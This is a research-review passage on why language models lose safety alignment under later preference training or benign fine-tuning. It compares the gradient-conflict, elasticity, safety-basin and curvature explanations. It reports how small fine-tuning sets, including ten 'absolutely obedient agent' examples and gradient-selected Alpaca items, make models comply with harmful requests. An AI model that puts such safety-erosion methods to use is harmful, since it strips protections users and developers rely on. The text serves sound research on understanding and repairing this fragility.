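Bhandari and colleagues checked whether the new objective's gradient opposed the old one's. During the second round, they computed both gradients over the LoRA weights, using a fixed batch of pairs to estimate the old one. The cosine of the angle between two gradients is −1 if they are opposed, 0 if they are at right angles and 1 if they point the same way. The average cosine was between −0.007 and 0.028 in all eight runs, equivalent to angles of 88.4 to 90.4 degrees.

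They cautiously conclude that direct opposition is not the main cause of the losses, and suggest drift or the lack of old data in the second round instead. The cosines do rule out a direct conflict in the LoRA weights, but they are close to zero both when the earlier margin fell and when it rose, so they cannot explain either result. When honesty training came first on UltraFeedback, the honesty margin later rose by 7.783 with an average cosine of −0.001. When helpfulness training came first on HH-RLHF, the helpfulness margin later fell by 0.503 with a cosine of −0.007. The curvature of the loss function may also matter.

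A second check compared the LoRA weights. The second round moved them by 4.5% to 16.1% of their length after the first round, again at right angles. This suggests that it did not simply reverse the first round, but the evidence is weaker than it seems because most of that length is probably left over from LoRA's random start. LoRA's matrix A normally starts with random numbers. For an adapter of this size, the software's default random numbers have a combined length of about 48.9, and the reported length after the first round is between 48.8 and 49.4 in every run. An update at right angles to the weights could therefore still undo much of what the first round taught.

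### A training reference that moves

Each round limits how far the model may move from its training reference, but that reference is the previous round's model, so changes can add up across rounds. Suppose each round lowers the log-probability of refusing some harmful request by 1, which multiplies the probability of a refusal by 0.37. A model that starts with a 0.9 probability of refusing would have a probability of 0.33 after one round and about 0.006 after five.

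Keeping the original model as the training reference would limit the total distance, but it has a cost of its own. For the objective behind DPO, the ideal result of a round is the reference model's probability for each answer multiplied by exp(r/β), where r is the reward that the preferences imply. If π₀ is the original model and the reference moves, two ideal rounds give

π₂ ∝ π₀ · exp( (r₁ + r₂) / β )

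If the second round uses the model from the first round as its reference, the ideal result still includes the old reward r₁. If it uses π₀ again, the ideal result is π₀ · exp(r₂/β), which doesn't include r₁. So in theory a moving reference preserves old preferences but allows unlimited drift from the original model, while a fixed reference limits drift but loses the old preferences. Real training falls short of the ideal in either case, because the second round contains only new prompts and its loss doesn't measure the model's behavior on any others.

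If every later round lowered the HH-RLHF model's harmlessness margin by another 0.218, the fifth would push it below the original model. If every round instead removed the same proportion, 24%, the margin would fall from 0.925 to about 0.24 after five. Bhandari and colleagues stopped at two rounds, so their experiment doesn't show how fast the losses would build up, or whether later rounds would restore some of the margin. They do cite the work on LifeAlign, a method for longer sequences of preferences, as evidence that such sequences can cause forgetting.

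### Which stage sets the values that a model expresses?

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) studied answers that models wrote themselves, whereas margins are measured on answers written by someone else. They asked models 550 questions on eleven contested topics, such as whether to stop immigration, and had GPT-4o classify each answer as supporting, neutral or opposing. They repeated this at many points in training, starting from Llama 3 and Qwen3 models with 3 to 8 billion weights that had only been pre-trained.

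Supervised fine-tuning changed the model's answers early, and the direction depended on the dataset. When a Llama model with 3 billion weights was trained on WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, its probability of giving a neutral answer on immigration rose by 0.38 and came close to its peak within the first 9% of training. When the same model was trained on Alpaca, a set of machine-written instructions and answers, its probability of giving a supportive answer rose by 0.15. Each shift matched the most common stance in the dataset. Of the examples that Bhatia and colleagues found relevant to their topics, 72.3% in WildChat were neutral and 67% in Alpaca were supportive, although people use both datasets to teach general instruction following, not opinions.

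Preference training then had less effect. Bhatia and colleagues used HH-RLHF and UltraFeedback, two of the datasets in the sequential DPO study. In the three topics they tabulate for UltraFeedback, DPO changed no stance by more than 0.13. SimPO, a relative of DPO that needs no reference model, raised support for action on climate change by 0.27, so their description of preference training's effect as minimal doesn't fit every method they tried.

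Their explanation is that the preferred and rejected answers in these datasets rarely take different sides. To test it, they had a larger model write one supporting and one opposing answer to each of 9,453 prompts. When they marked the supporting answers as preferred, DPO raised support for immigration by 0.53. When they swapped the labels, it raised opposition to immigration by 0.46 and to abortion by 0.90. PPO, a reinforcement-learning method with a KL penalty, barely changed support for immigration with either labeling.

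So supervised fine-tuning set the stances of these models, but a later stage could overturn them if the responses in its preference pairs differed specifically in stance. Reward margins are also a poor guide to such stances. UltraFeedback pairs raised reward margins by several points in Bhandari and colleagues' experiments, but DPO on UltraFeedback barely changed opinions on abortion or immigration.

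Commercial models provide similar evidence. In an informal 2026 post, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported applying only supervised fine-tuning to the pre-trained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. On tests of unsafe answers, over-refusal and cheating at programming tasks, the resulting models scored much like the released ones, which had been through further stages such as reinforcement learning. The team warns against assuming that this holds for other model families. The comparison also doesn't show whether the later stages were harmless in themselves or contained safety data that offset any damage.

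### Counting what post-training removes

Studies of continual learning often report severe forgetting, but they tend to use training sequences designed to study forgetting. In *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025) examined models that developers had trained for actual use. They tested almost 30 combinations of model and training on twelve public multiple-choice tests, using models with up to 32 billion weights.

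They count forgetting question by question. Suppose a model answers 80% of four-option questions correctly before an update and 75% after it. The average has fallen by 5 points, but perhaps 10% of the questions went from right to wrong and 5% from wrong to right. Some of those changes are luck. If the model guesses whenever it doesn't know, the 20% that it got wrong imply that it guessed another 6.7% correctly, since one guess in four succeeds. A quarter of those lucky answers, about 1.7% of all questions, would turn wrong by chance. Subtracting them leaves 8.3% as genuine forgetting. In general, for k options and accuracies a before and b after, the share to subtract is

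(1 − a)(1 − b) / (k − 1)

The most relevant models are instruction-tuned ones that developers trained further on about a thousand examples of worked reasoning. Harmon and colleagues include a group of questions on safety and truthfulness, drawn from tests of moral judgement, law, common falsehoods and safety. The table compares small updates with some much larger ones, using results corrected for chance.

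| Further training | Weights | Data | Safety and truth: forgotten | Safety and truth: gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1.1, reasoning | 7 billion | Small | 7.5% | 9.4% |
| s1.1, reasoning | 32 billion | Small | 4.5% | 5.2% |
| LIMO, reasoning | 32 billion | Small | 2.9% | 5.0% |
| OpenThinker3, mixed reasoning | 7 billion | Large | 8.7% | 7.5% |
| Nemotron, code reasoning | 7 billion | Large | 14.2% | 8.6% |
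| OpenMath2, mathematics | 8 billion | Large | 19.5% | 4.0% |

Harmon and colleagues describe forgetting after small updates as low. Larger models forgot less, and among large updates, training on code or mathematics alone caused more forgetting than training on a broad mixture. But the s1.1 model with 7 billion weights forgot the answers to 7.5% of the questions, even though its overall score rose. By the same correction, it knew about 50% of the answers before the update, so it forgot roughly one in seven of those.

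Some of these losses occurred because the models answered in the wrong format. The code models, for example, often gave a number where the question asked for a letter, or put the answer inside a program. Choosing the right option in a question about safety also differs from refusing a dangerous request. In the experiments of Alssum and colleagues, training on school mathematics made models worse at refusing, and a multiple-choice test might have shown little of that damage.

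### What predicts loss, stability or gain?

Bhandari and colleagues attribute the different outcomes to how compatible the objectives are, how strong the training signal is, and the order in which they are taught. But their four settings also differ in other ways, including the amount of training. The UltraFeedback rounds had 875 training steps each and the HelpSteer2 rounds about 60, so compatibility alone may not explain the larger changes.

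Their figures allow a closer test of whether the objectives are compatible. Each objective came first in one run and second in the other, so the effect of harmlessness training on helpfulness, for example, can be compared between the original model and one that had just been trained for helpfulness.

| New training | Effect measured on | Change in margin, starting from the original model | Change in margin, after training on the old objective |
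|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness (HH-RLHF) | Helpfulness | −0.508 | −0.503 |
| Helpfulness (HH-RLHF) | Harmlessness | −0.362 | −0.218 |
| Coherence | Verbosity | −0.363 | −0.273 |
| Verbosity | Coherence | −0.005 | −0.205 |
| Harmlessness (PKU-SafeRLHF) | Helpfulness | +0.761 | +0.608 |
| Helpfulness (PKU-SafeRLHF) | Harmlessness | +1.318 | +2.859 |
| Honesty | Instruction following | +6.152 | +6.919 |
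| Instruction following | Honesty | +7.471 | +7.783 |

The direction is the same in every row. On HH-RLHF, harmlessness training lowered helpfulness by half a point whether or not the model had first learned to be more helpful, so most of that loss looks like a direct effect of the new data rather than forgetting of earlier training.

The comparison also suggests a different explanation for the stability of harmlessness on PKU-SafeRLHF. Bhandari and colleagues attribute it to the strong signal in the harmlessness pairs, but the old preference may have survived because the new data supported it. In most of that dataset's helpfulness pairs, the preferred answer is benign, and training on these pairs alone raised accuracy on harmlessness from 50% to 73.5%. On HH-RLHF, where the helpfulness data conflicted with harmlessness from the start, the harmlessness preference was partly lost.

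An old preference is therefore likely to weaken when the new examples, used alone, weaken it, and likely to strengthen when they strengthen it. The outcome is harder to predict when the new examples seem to have no effect on their own. Verbosity training barely changed coherence in the original model, where accuracy was 51.2%, but it cut accuracy from 66% to 57% in the model that had already learned coherence. Helpfulness on PKU-SafeRLHF followed the same pattern in accuracy, though not in margin. These two cases look most like forgetting in the strict sense, because the new training had little visible effect unless the model had already learned the old preference. The pattern rests on eight comparisons on one 8-billion-weight model and needs testing elsewhere, but it suggests that apparently neutral data can still weaken an earlier preference.

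## Why can training on harmless data weaken old values?

By 2023 anyone could download and fine-tune Llama 2, and OpenAI had begun to let customers fine-tune GPT-3.5 Turbo. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) tested whether the models' safety training survived fine-tuning in *Fine-Tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. They trained both models for one pass on each of two general collections of instructions and answers, Alpaca and Dolly, in separate runs. They also trained Llama 2 on LLaVA-Instruct, which teaches a model to discuss images. They then gave each model 330 harmful instructions, 30 for each of eleven uses that Meta's or OpenAI's policies prohibit. GPT-4 scored every answer from 1 to 5 for harmfulness, and the table gives the share of answers that scored 5.

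| Model | Fine-tuning data | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama 2 chat (7 billion weights) | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama 2 chat (7 billion weights) | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| Llama 2 chat (7 billion weights) | LLaVA-Instruct | 0.0% | 18.8% |

The starting rates differ because each dataset came with its own system prompt, which the researchers used both before and after training. Fine-tuning on 100 openly harmful examples raised Llama 2's rate far more, to 80%, but that result is less surprising.

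In every run on harmless data, models complied with requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning more often than with other harmful requests. When Llama 2 was trained on Alpaca, a higher learning rate and smaller batches generally made it more harmful. Extra passes through the data did not reliably do so, perhaps because an overtrained model also gets worse at answering harmful requests.

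Qi and colleagues suggested that the cause was either catastrophic forgetting of the safety training or a tension between being helpful and being harmless, but they didn't test one explanation against the other. Later researchers have proposed more precise mechanisms.

### Do the old and new gradients conflict?

Most examples in Alpaca and Dolly pair a request with an answer that fulfils it. Training on them rewards compliance, and if the same weights decide whether the model complies with a harmful request, the new gradient will oppose the old one. But whenever small steps of plain gradient descent raise the old loss, the two gradients must oppose each other at some point, whatever the deeper cause. Gradient conflict therefore explains the damage only if the opposition exists, and can be measured, at the start of the update.

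In *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) assume that a small set of directions in weight space matters much more to alignment than the rest. They calculate that if the new gradient has a component of size c in those directions, the weights move about ct along them in training time t. The old loss grows with the square of that distance, so the damage begins at once and quadruples when training time doubles.

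One experiment supports the idea that gradients identify harmful updates. Earlier researchers had used gradients to pick 100 Alpaca examples likely to weaken the alignment of Llama 2. Springer and colleagues trained all 3 billion weights of a Llama 3.2 model on those examples, and its average harmfulness on a scale from 1 to 5 rose from 1.11 to 3.70. Training on 100 random Alpaca examples raised it to 1.76. When they used LoRA instead, the selected examples did no more damage than the random ones (1.18 against 1.31).

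Conflict between the old and new gradients is hard to measure in advance. If alignment training ran until the old loss stopped falling, the old gradient is close to zero when the update begins, and its measured direction depends mostly on which examples are in the batch. The angle between the gradients is also hard to interpret, because in a model with 7 billion weights, even two random directions are almost always nearly at right angles, with an average cosine of about 0.00001, ignoring sign. Common optimisers such as AdamW also rescale the step for each weight, so the model doesn't move exactly along the measured gradient.

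### A pull back towards pre-training

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) offer a second explanation, based on the size of the datasets. In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, they argue that an aligned model tends to return to its pre-trained behaviour when further training disturbs it, a tendency they call elasticity.

The argument treats a language model as a way of compressing text. A token the model gives a probability of 1/2 takes one bit to store, and one with a probability of 1/8 takes three. A model that predicts a dataset well therefore compresses it well, and a rising loss is the same as a worsening compression rate.

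Their theorem uses a very large dataset, D₁, to represent pre-training, a much smaller one, D₂, to represent alignment, and a still smaller one, D₃, to represent a later disturbance. As D₃ grows, the model compresses both D₁ and D₂ less well, but compression of D₂ worsens faster, by a factor of the order of |D₁|/|D₂|. If pre-training used 2 trillion tokens and alignment used 20 million, that ratio is 100,000.

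Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs joined end to end. The same force acts on both, and each stretches in inverse proportion to its stiffness. If one spring is 100 times as stiff as the other and lengthens by 1 millimetre, the weaker one lengthens by 10 centimetres. In a language model, the size of each dataset takes the place of the stiffness, and the change in KL divergence from that dataset takes the place of the stretch:

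F ∝ |Dᵢ| · ΔKLᵢ

The theorem depends on strong assumptions. It treats the three datasets as independent and assumes that in each, a few outputs account for most of the probability (a Pareto distribution), which Ji and colleagues name as the main theoretical limitation. It also describes a model trained on all three datasets together, whereas real training is sequential. The examples a model sees last can influence it far more than their share of the total, which is how a few thousand alignment examples can change a model trained on trillions of tokens.

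The experiments test two predictions. The first, resistance, is that a model should be easier to move back towards its pre-trained state than away from it. Ji and colleagues fine-tuned Llama models with 7 to 13 billion weights and saved three successive copies of each. They then trained earlier copies on the answers of later ones (forward) and later copies on the answers of earlier ones (backward). Backward training gave a lower loss in all 27 comparisons, though some gaps were tiny (0.1719 against 0.1721 in one case). The two directions train on different answers, so part of the difference could be because earlier copies write text that is easier to predict.

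The second prediction is rebound, meaning that a more deeply aligned model reverts faster. The researchers trained Llama 2 and a Gemma model with 2 billion weights on 1,000 to 10,000 safe answers, then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones. Models trained on more safe answers started out safer but lost their safety faster, and after enough unsafe examples they were less safe than the others. The decline then levelled off. Among Qwen models with 0.5 to 7 billion weights, the initial drop was steeper in the larger ones. It was also steeper in versions of TinyLlama with more pre-training, although these ranged only from 2 to 3 trillion tokens.

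The rebound tests used unsafe answers, which contradict the safe ones, so they don't explain damage from harmless data. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) come closer to an explanation in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*. They trained Llama 3.1 (8 billion weights) and Qwen 2.5 (7 billion) on 3,000 Dolly examples, chosen at random or by the size of their gradients. They then measured how far the trained models were from the aligned model and from the pre-trained one.

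| Llama 3.1 trained on | KL from the aligned model | KL from the pre-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Examples with moderate gradients | 0.06 | 0.68 |
| Random examples | 0.11 | 0.55 |
| Examples with the largest gradients | 0.14 | 0.51 |

The runs that moved further from the aligned model ended nearer to the pre-trained one, and the runs on Qwen followed the same order. This fits elasticity, but the large-gradient examples were mostly tasks that require a short answer where the aligned model would write a long one. Some of the movement may therefore be a change of style, and the KL figures don't separate changes in style from changes in refusals.

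Dataset size also cannot fully explain why old values weaken. Springer and colleagues took models with the same pre-training and alignment and fine-tuned them on equal numbers of random or selected Alpaca examples. When every weight could change, one set raised harmfulness about four times as much as the other.

### The safety basin

Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, looked at how safety depends on the weights themselves. They took four aligned models with 7 to 8 billion weights, moved the weights in random directions and measured the attack success rate along the way:

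f(α) = S(θ + α d)

Here θ is the aligned model's weights, d is a random direction scaled to the size of each layer's weights, α is the distance moved along d, and S is the attack success rate on 80 AdvBench prompts. An α of 0.1 changes each layer's weights by a tenth of their overall size.

Peng and colleagues found a region around every model's original weights, which they call the safety basin, where the attack success rate stayed as low as at the start. Just outside this region, the rate jumped. Scores on tests of knowledge and mathematics instead peaked at the original weights and declined gradually on either side. A later paper, *AsFT* (2025), formally defines the basin as the set of bounded random changes that keep S below a chosen threshold.

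Some of the sharpness may come from how Peng and colleagues measured safety. They made the models always choose the most probable next token and identified refusals by looking for keywords, so a steady decline in the probability of refusal could appear as a sudden rise in the attack success rate. For example, if a refusal is between 7 and 20 times as probable as compliance for every harmful prompt, dividing all those ratios by 6 leaves the attack success rate at zero, while dividing them by 21 raises it to 100%.

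To compare models, Peng and colleagues proposed the VISAGE score:

VISAGE = average of (100 − S), over α from −0.5 to 0.5, leaving out points where S = 100

As printed, the formula measures the basin's depth and can miss its width. Suppose seven evenly spaced points have attack success rates of 100, 40, 0, 0, 0, 40 and 100. The formula leaves out the two outer points, so the score is (60 + 100 + 100 + 100 + 60)/5, or 84. A narrower basin with vertical walls and rates of 100, 100, 0, 0, 0, 100 and 100 gets a higher score, 100. Peng and colleagues describe the score as an average depth, but Bach and colleagues treat it as a measure of the basin's volume.

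The score depends on the system prompt as well as on the weights. Llama 2 scored 85.3 with its default prompt and 80.7 without one. An early version of Mistral fell from 74.1 to 20.8 when Peng and colleagues removed its prompt, so a developer could greatly change a model's score without training it.

Peng and colleagues tested on two models whether a higher score predicts that a model will withstand fine-tuning. After each model was trained on ten harmful examples, attacks succeeded 85.2% of the time on Llama 2 and 89.2% of the time on Vicuna, which had the lower score. This is weak evidence, because it comes from only two models, the gap is four points, and most attacks succeeded on both.

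Bach and colleagues tested this with harmless data. After training on 3,000 random Dolly examples, Qwen's VISAGE score fell from 78.5 to 57.0, and its attack success rate on the unperturbed model rose from 2.1% to 12.7%. Llama's score fell from 67.7 to 52.8, and its rate rose from 3.2% to 9.8%. So the training made the models less safe and also made further random changes to their weights more harmful. Other researchers now use the score to judge repairs, as in *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning* (2025).

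The largest gap in the account is that a basin that looks wide in random directions may be narrow along the path that training takes. Peng and colleagues themselves point out that a random direction is almost at right angles to this path. A rough calculation suggests that the basin is narrow along it. In the ten-example attack by Qi and colleagues, Llama 2 was trained for five steps at a learning rate of 0.00005. AdamW moves a weight by about the learning rate at each step, so no weight moved much more than 0.00025, which is about 1% of a typical weight if such weights are around 0.02. The scans by Peng and colleagues went up to 50% in steps of about 5%, so a region that looks flat on them must extend to random changes of at least several per cent. Yet after the much smaller change in the attack, half of Llama 2's answers received the worst harmfulness score.

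The basin picture describes what happens when an update reaches the edge, but it doesn't explain why training on harmless data would move the model toward that edge.

### Curvature, and an example with two weights

Springer and colleagues offer such a reason. Their theory is easiest to follow in a model with only two weights, a and b. Suppose alignment training has left both at zero, and the old loss is

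L₁ = (100a² + b²)/2

A change in a costs 100 times as much as an equal change in b. Now a developer updates the model on a new task with the loss

L₂ = (b − 1)²/2 − ab/2 + a²/2 + 1/6

The 1/6 only makes the lowest possible value zero. The new gradient has two components:

∂L₂/∂a = a − b/2

∂L₂/∂b = b − 1 − a/2

At (0, 0) they are 0 and −1, so the first step raises b and leaves the sensitive weight a untouched. But as soon as b is above zero, the first component becomes negative, and training begins to raise a too. The term −ab/2 is responsible, because it makes the new task easier when a and b grow together. With a step size of 0.1, training proceeds like this:

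| Step | a | b | New loss | Old loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.667 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.100 | 0.572 | 0.005 |
| 5 | 0.041 | 0.412 | 0.332 | 0.168 |
| 10 | 0.134 | 0.669 | 0.186 | 1.12 |
| 20 | 0.321 | 0.962 | 0.065 | 5.62 |
| 50 | 0.590 | 1.256 | 0.003 | 18.2 |
| End | 2/3 | 4/3 | 0 | 23.1 |

After ten steps, training has achieved 72% of the possible improvement on the new task, and the old loss is less than 5% of its final value. Achieving the remaining 28% multiplies the old loss by about 20, so a developer who tested the old behaviour at step ten might wrongly conclude that the update was safe. The new loss does not measure performance on the old task, and the later increase in the old loss was not apparent from the first step.

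Springer and colleagues generalise this into three conditions, which together they call the Alignment Instability Condition.

1. Alignment is sensitive to only a few directions. They identify these with the Fisher information matrix F, which describes how quickly the model's output probabilities change as its weights move. A small change Δθ produces a KL divergence of about ½ ΔθᵀFΔθ. In the example, F has the entries 100 and 1, and a is the sensitive direction.
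2. The new gradient at the start is almost at right angles to those directions.
3. The new gradient turns towards them as the weights move. Springer and colleagues call this curvature coupling and write γ for its strength.

If g is the new gradient at the start and H is the matrix of its derivatives, the path in early training is

θ(t) − θ(0) ≈ −t g + (t²/2) H g

The first term is the initial direction and the second is the bend. In the example g = (0, −1) and Hg = (1/2, −1), so a grows as t²/4, where t is the number of steps times the step size. The old loss due to a is 50a², or about 3.1t⁴. The general law has the same form. Movement along the sensitive directions grows with t², the damage grows with the square of the movement, and alignment loss therefore grows at least in proportion to

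λ γ² t⁴

where λ is the smallest curvature among the sensitive directions. Doubling the training time multiplies the damage by 16. This would make a smooth process look like a sudden failure after a quiet start.

The law assumes that the model starts at an optimum for the alignment skill, though an appendix replaces this with a weaker condition on the local shape of the loss. It also assumes that the losses are smooth and that training follows the gradient continuously, without momentum or small-batch noise. The initial overlap with the sensitive directions must be small enough for the bend to outweigh it. If those directions rotate during training, the coupling must be stronger than the rotation. Even when these conditions hold, the law covers only early training. In the example, the old loss stops rising at 23.1 because there is nothing left to improve on the new task.

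The proof as printed also doesn't establish that the damage grows with the fourth power of time in the early period it is meant to describe. Its lower bound on the damage subtracts an error that grows with t³, which is larger than t⁴ when t is small. The two-weight example avoids this problem because its old loss contains only squares. Even there, the movement of b adds about t²/2 to the old loss. This is larger than 3.1t⁴ until t reaches 0.4, so a plot of the total old loss would first show growth with the square of time.

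### What the curvature experiments measured

Springer and colleagues tested parts of the theory on Qwen3 (1.7 billion weights) and Llama 3.2 (3 billion). They estimated F from 100 safe answers and found that a few directions accounted for most of the curvature, as the first condition requires. They didn't measure how the damage grows over time or the coupling γ, which would take too much computation at this scale.

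They also computed an overlap score, which measures how far a finished update moved the weights in the sensitive directions. When they trained every weight, the score distinguished most of the damaging datasets from the harmless ones, but not the selected Alpaca examples. With LoRA, the score wasn't clearly related to harmfulness. Computing the score requires the weight changes, so a developer has to train the model before learning how risky the update was.

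The table gives average harmfulness on AdvBench from 1 to 5, as scored by Gemini 2.5 Flash.

| Fine-tuning data | Qwen3, LoRA | Qwen3, all weights | Llama 3.2, LoRA | Llama 3.2, all weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.24 | 1.24 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| Dialogue summaries | 2.07 | 2.15 | 1.10 | 1.77 |
| 100 random Alpaca examples | 2.68 | 2.92 | 1.31 | 1.76 |
| 100 school mathematics problems | 3.63 | 3.42 | 1.10 | 1.38 |
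| 100 selected Alpaca examples | 3.15 | 3.68 | 1.18 | 3.70 |
| 100 openly harmful examples | 4.55 | 3.98 | 4.89 | 4.51 |

The paper's own figures contradict its claims that the damage is unavoidable and that every kind of fine-tuning made the models more harmful. Training Llama with LoRA on dialogue summaries or mathematics did not make it more harmful. The same mathematics problems made Qwen much more harmful, but Springer and colleagues trained Qwen at twice Llama's learning rate. Since Qi and colleagues found that a higher learning rate increases the damage, the difference between the models may be due as much to the training settings as to the models' geometry.

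### Do the explanations compete?

Bhandari and colleagues found that old and new gradients stayed almost at right angles throughout a second round of preference training. This is evidence against strong gradient conflict, but a slight overlap could still accumulate.

The curvature theory assumes near-orthogonal gradients at the start, which matches that part of the finding, but it also predicts that the overlap grows as training continues. In the two-weight example, the cosine between the old and new gradients reaches about −0.5 after ten steps. In a real model, the overlap might grow in a few sensitive directions while millions of other weights keep the overall cosine near zero. The measurement is therefore compatible with the theory but doesn't confirm it. A better test would track the gradient within the sensitive directions alone.

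Elasticity concerns the model's outputs, so it doesn't predict the angle between gradients. The cases in which an earlier preference grew stronger during the second round are hard to explain by elasticity, because a universal pull back towards pre-training would have weakened that preference. However, the theorem doesn't cover these cases, since it assumes independent datasets and the preferences that grew stronger rewarded much the same answers as the new ones. The safety basin is also compatible with near-orthogonal gradients, but orthogonality alone cannot explain the damage, since the random directions that Peng and colleagues found to be safe over some distance are nearly orthogonal too.

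These explanations mostly answer different questions and can be true together. The new loss may bend an update into sensitive directions, where a small change takes the model out of the basin. The old and new gradients would then conflict, even if they didn't at the start, and the attack success rate would jump once refusals became less probable than compliance. If the model's outputs also moved towards those of the pre-trained model, that would match what elasticity predicts. This sequence is plausible, but its parts have only been tested separately, and no experiment has followed all of it in one model.

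The elasticity and curvature accounts differ on what makes a model fragile. In the elasticity account, fragility depends on the amount of pre-training data relative to alignment data, which plays no part in the curvature theory. The evidence on model size is also mixed. Ji and colleagues found that larger models lost their safety faster under unsafe training, while Peng and colleagues found a wider basin around a larger model. These findings can both be true, since one concerns training and the other random changes, but they give little guidance about models much larger than those tested. To test the two accounts, researchers could take models that differ only in how much pre-training they had, align them identically, and update them on the same harmless data while measuring the coupling γ. If fragility rose with pre-training while γ stayed the same, that would favour the elasticity account.

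All four explanations also leave open whether the lost behaviour is gone from the weights. If a model still contained what it needs to refuse but no longer used it (disrupted routing), the old loss would rise in the same way.

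## Is a lost value erased, or still present and not used?

When an updated model stops refusing harmful requests, its developer needs to know how much training will restore the refusals. If the model still contains what alignment training taught but doesn't use it, a few examples that the developer could write by hand might be enough. If the update erased it, the developer has to teach it again, perhaps with thousands of examples they don't have.

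### Facts that survive a collapse

The clearest evidence of reversible forgetting concerns facts, not values. Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, call forgetting spurious when performance falls but the knowledge behind it remains. What fails, they argue, is "task alignment", the ability to apply knowledge to a particular task, which is a different thing from alignment with norms. Suppose new training turns the weights θ₁ into θ₂, and a brief repair turns θ₂ into θ₃. The forgetting was spurious if

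L₁(θ₂) ≫ L₁(θ₁), but L₁(θ₃) ≈ L₁(θ₁)

and the repair data contain none of the knowledge that L₁ tests. Without that last condition, the repair might simply teach the old material again.

Zheng and colleagues invented 200,000 people, each with a birthday, a university, an employer and three other attributes. They trained a 12-layer model from scratch on biographies of 100,000 of them, then on questions about people in those biographies, and finally on questions about 20,000 new people. Within 150 steps of the final stage, accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10%. They also took copies of the model from throughout training, retrained each on half of the old questions, and tested it on the other half. One person's birthday can't be inferred from another's, so correct answers had to come from information already in the weights. Accuracy on the other half stayed near 100%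 for copies taken during the drop and was still 96% for the copy taken at the end.

*When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) explains how a model can lose access to many facts at once. If the answers to the new questions all come from one part of the vocabulary, training shifts the model's internal representations of old and new facts in a shared direction, towards those answers. For example, the right answer to an old question might score 8, the next-best old answer 5, and the best new answer 4. A shift that adds 6 to the new answers raises the best of them to 10, so the model gives that answer instead. The right answer still outscores the next-best old answer by 8 to 5, and subtracting the shift makes it the top answer again.

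In Palit and colleagues' experiments on invented facts, recall of old facts collapsed, partly recovered while training continued on new facts alone, and then slowly declined. The recovery depends on normalisation, a step that holds each internal representation to a fixed size. Within that size, a large shift shared across representations leaves little room for what distinguishes one fact from another, so training shrinks the shift once the model has learned the individual new facts. The slow decline comes from small changes specific to each old fact, which accumulate and which no single correction can undo. Palit and colleagues regard only the slow decline as catastrophic.

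Refusals might disappear through a similar common shift, since nearly every answer in a dataset such as Alpaca complies with the request. But this is only an analogy, because the experiments tested factual recall.

### Ten refusals

Zheng and colleagues also trained a Llama 2 chat model with 7 billion weights on ten examples that recast it as an "absolutely obedient agent", and its safety score on AdvBench fell from 100% to 0%. They then collected the original model's refusals of ten harmful instructions and trained the damaged model on them for ten passes, which raised the score to about 99%.

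This is weaker evidence of survival than the biographies provide. A model can't work out one person's birthday from ten other people's, but ten refusals demonstrate the same rule that AdvBench tests, so the repair may have taught the rule again. A few examples can also teach new behaviour, as when Solaiman and Dennison changed the answers of unaligned GPT-3 models with 80 examples. The appendix to *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* shows that the prompt for testing the obedient model opened with the same command as its training examples. Some of the loss may therefore have been a learned reaction to that command.

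Zheng and colleagues propose freezing the input embeddings and the bottom layers, which process text first, because their measurements linked those layers to the loss of task alignment. On the biographies, this raised final accuracy on the old questions from 11% to 44%. Replaying a fifth of the old data gave 77%. In the safety experiment, freezing three layers lowered the attack success rate from 99.8% to 79.6%, and freezing six lowered it to 1.2%. They present this only as evidence that the forgetting was spurious, not as a defence against attacks. That conclusion is uncertain because the safety results don't show how well the frozen model learned its new identity, and it may have kept its refusals because it learned less. In a separate test of editing facts, freezing six layers from the start cut the edits' success rate from 62% to 51%.

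### Between recognising harm and refusing

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, looked inside the model for safety behaviour that survives fine-tuning. They argue that pre-training teaches a model to represent harmful content, and that alignment training teaches it to turn those representations into refusals. In their account, benign fine-tuning leaves the representations in place but disrupts the last layers, which route them to a refusal.

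In one experiment, Llama 3.1 (8 billion weights) and Qwen 2.5 (7 billion) received extra safety training until neither complied with any of the harmful test requests. Training all their weights on 100 Alpaca examples then raised the attack success rate to between 60% and 86%. On Llama, even the 100 examples whose gradients conflicted least with safety produced rates above 50%. The degree of conflict therefore affected how much safety was lost, but choosing the least conflicting examples did not prevent the loss.

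Their first measurement uses Fisher information, the curvature theory's measure of how strongly a model's output probabilities react to small changes in its weights. For 100 safety prompts, they computed g, the gradient of the log-probability of a refusal, for one block of weights at a time:

F = average of g gᵀ

The largest eigenvalue of F gives the sensitivity in the most sensitive direction. Safety training had reduced it about a hundredfold in most layers. After the 100 Alpaca examples, it rose 11.2-fold in one weight matrix of the last layer, but only 1.2-fold in a comparison model trained and tested on science questions. The eigenvalue kept falling in the middle layers.

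Part of this pattern follows from the formula. If a model can only refuse or comply, and refuses with probability p, the squared gradient with respect to the refusal's score is (1 − p)², which is 0.0001 when p is 0.99 and 0.25 when p is 0.5. F therefore tends to be small when a model refuses confidently and larger when it doesn't, whatever caused the change. The location of the rise is more informative, because the formula doesn't imply that F should rise in the last layers.

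The second measurement, called a logit lens, takes the model's internal state after each layer and calculates which words the model would be most likely to output if processing stopped there. On harmful prompts, the scores of refusal words still rose through the middle and late layers of the damaged model, but the scores of compliance words rose earlier and ended higher. This is the most direct sign that some of the model's tendency to refuse survives. A comparison with harmless prompts would show whether the rise in refusal scores is a response to harmful content.

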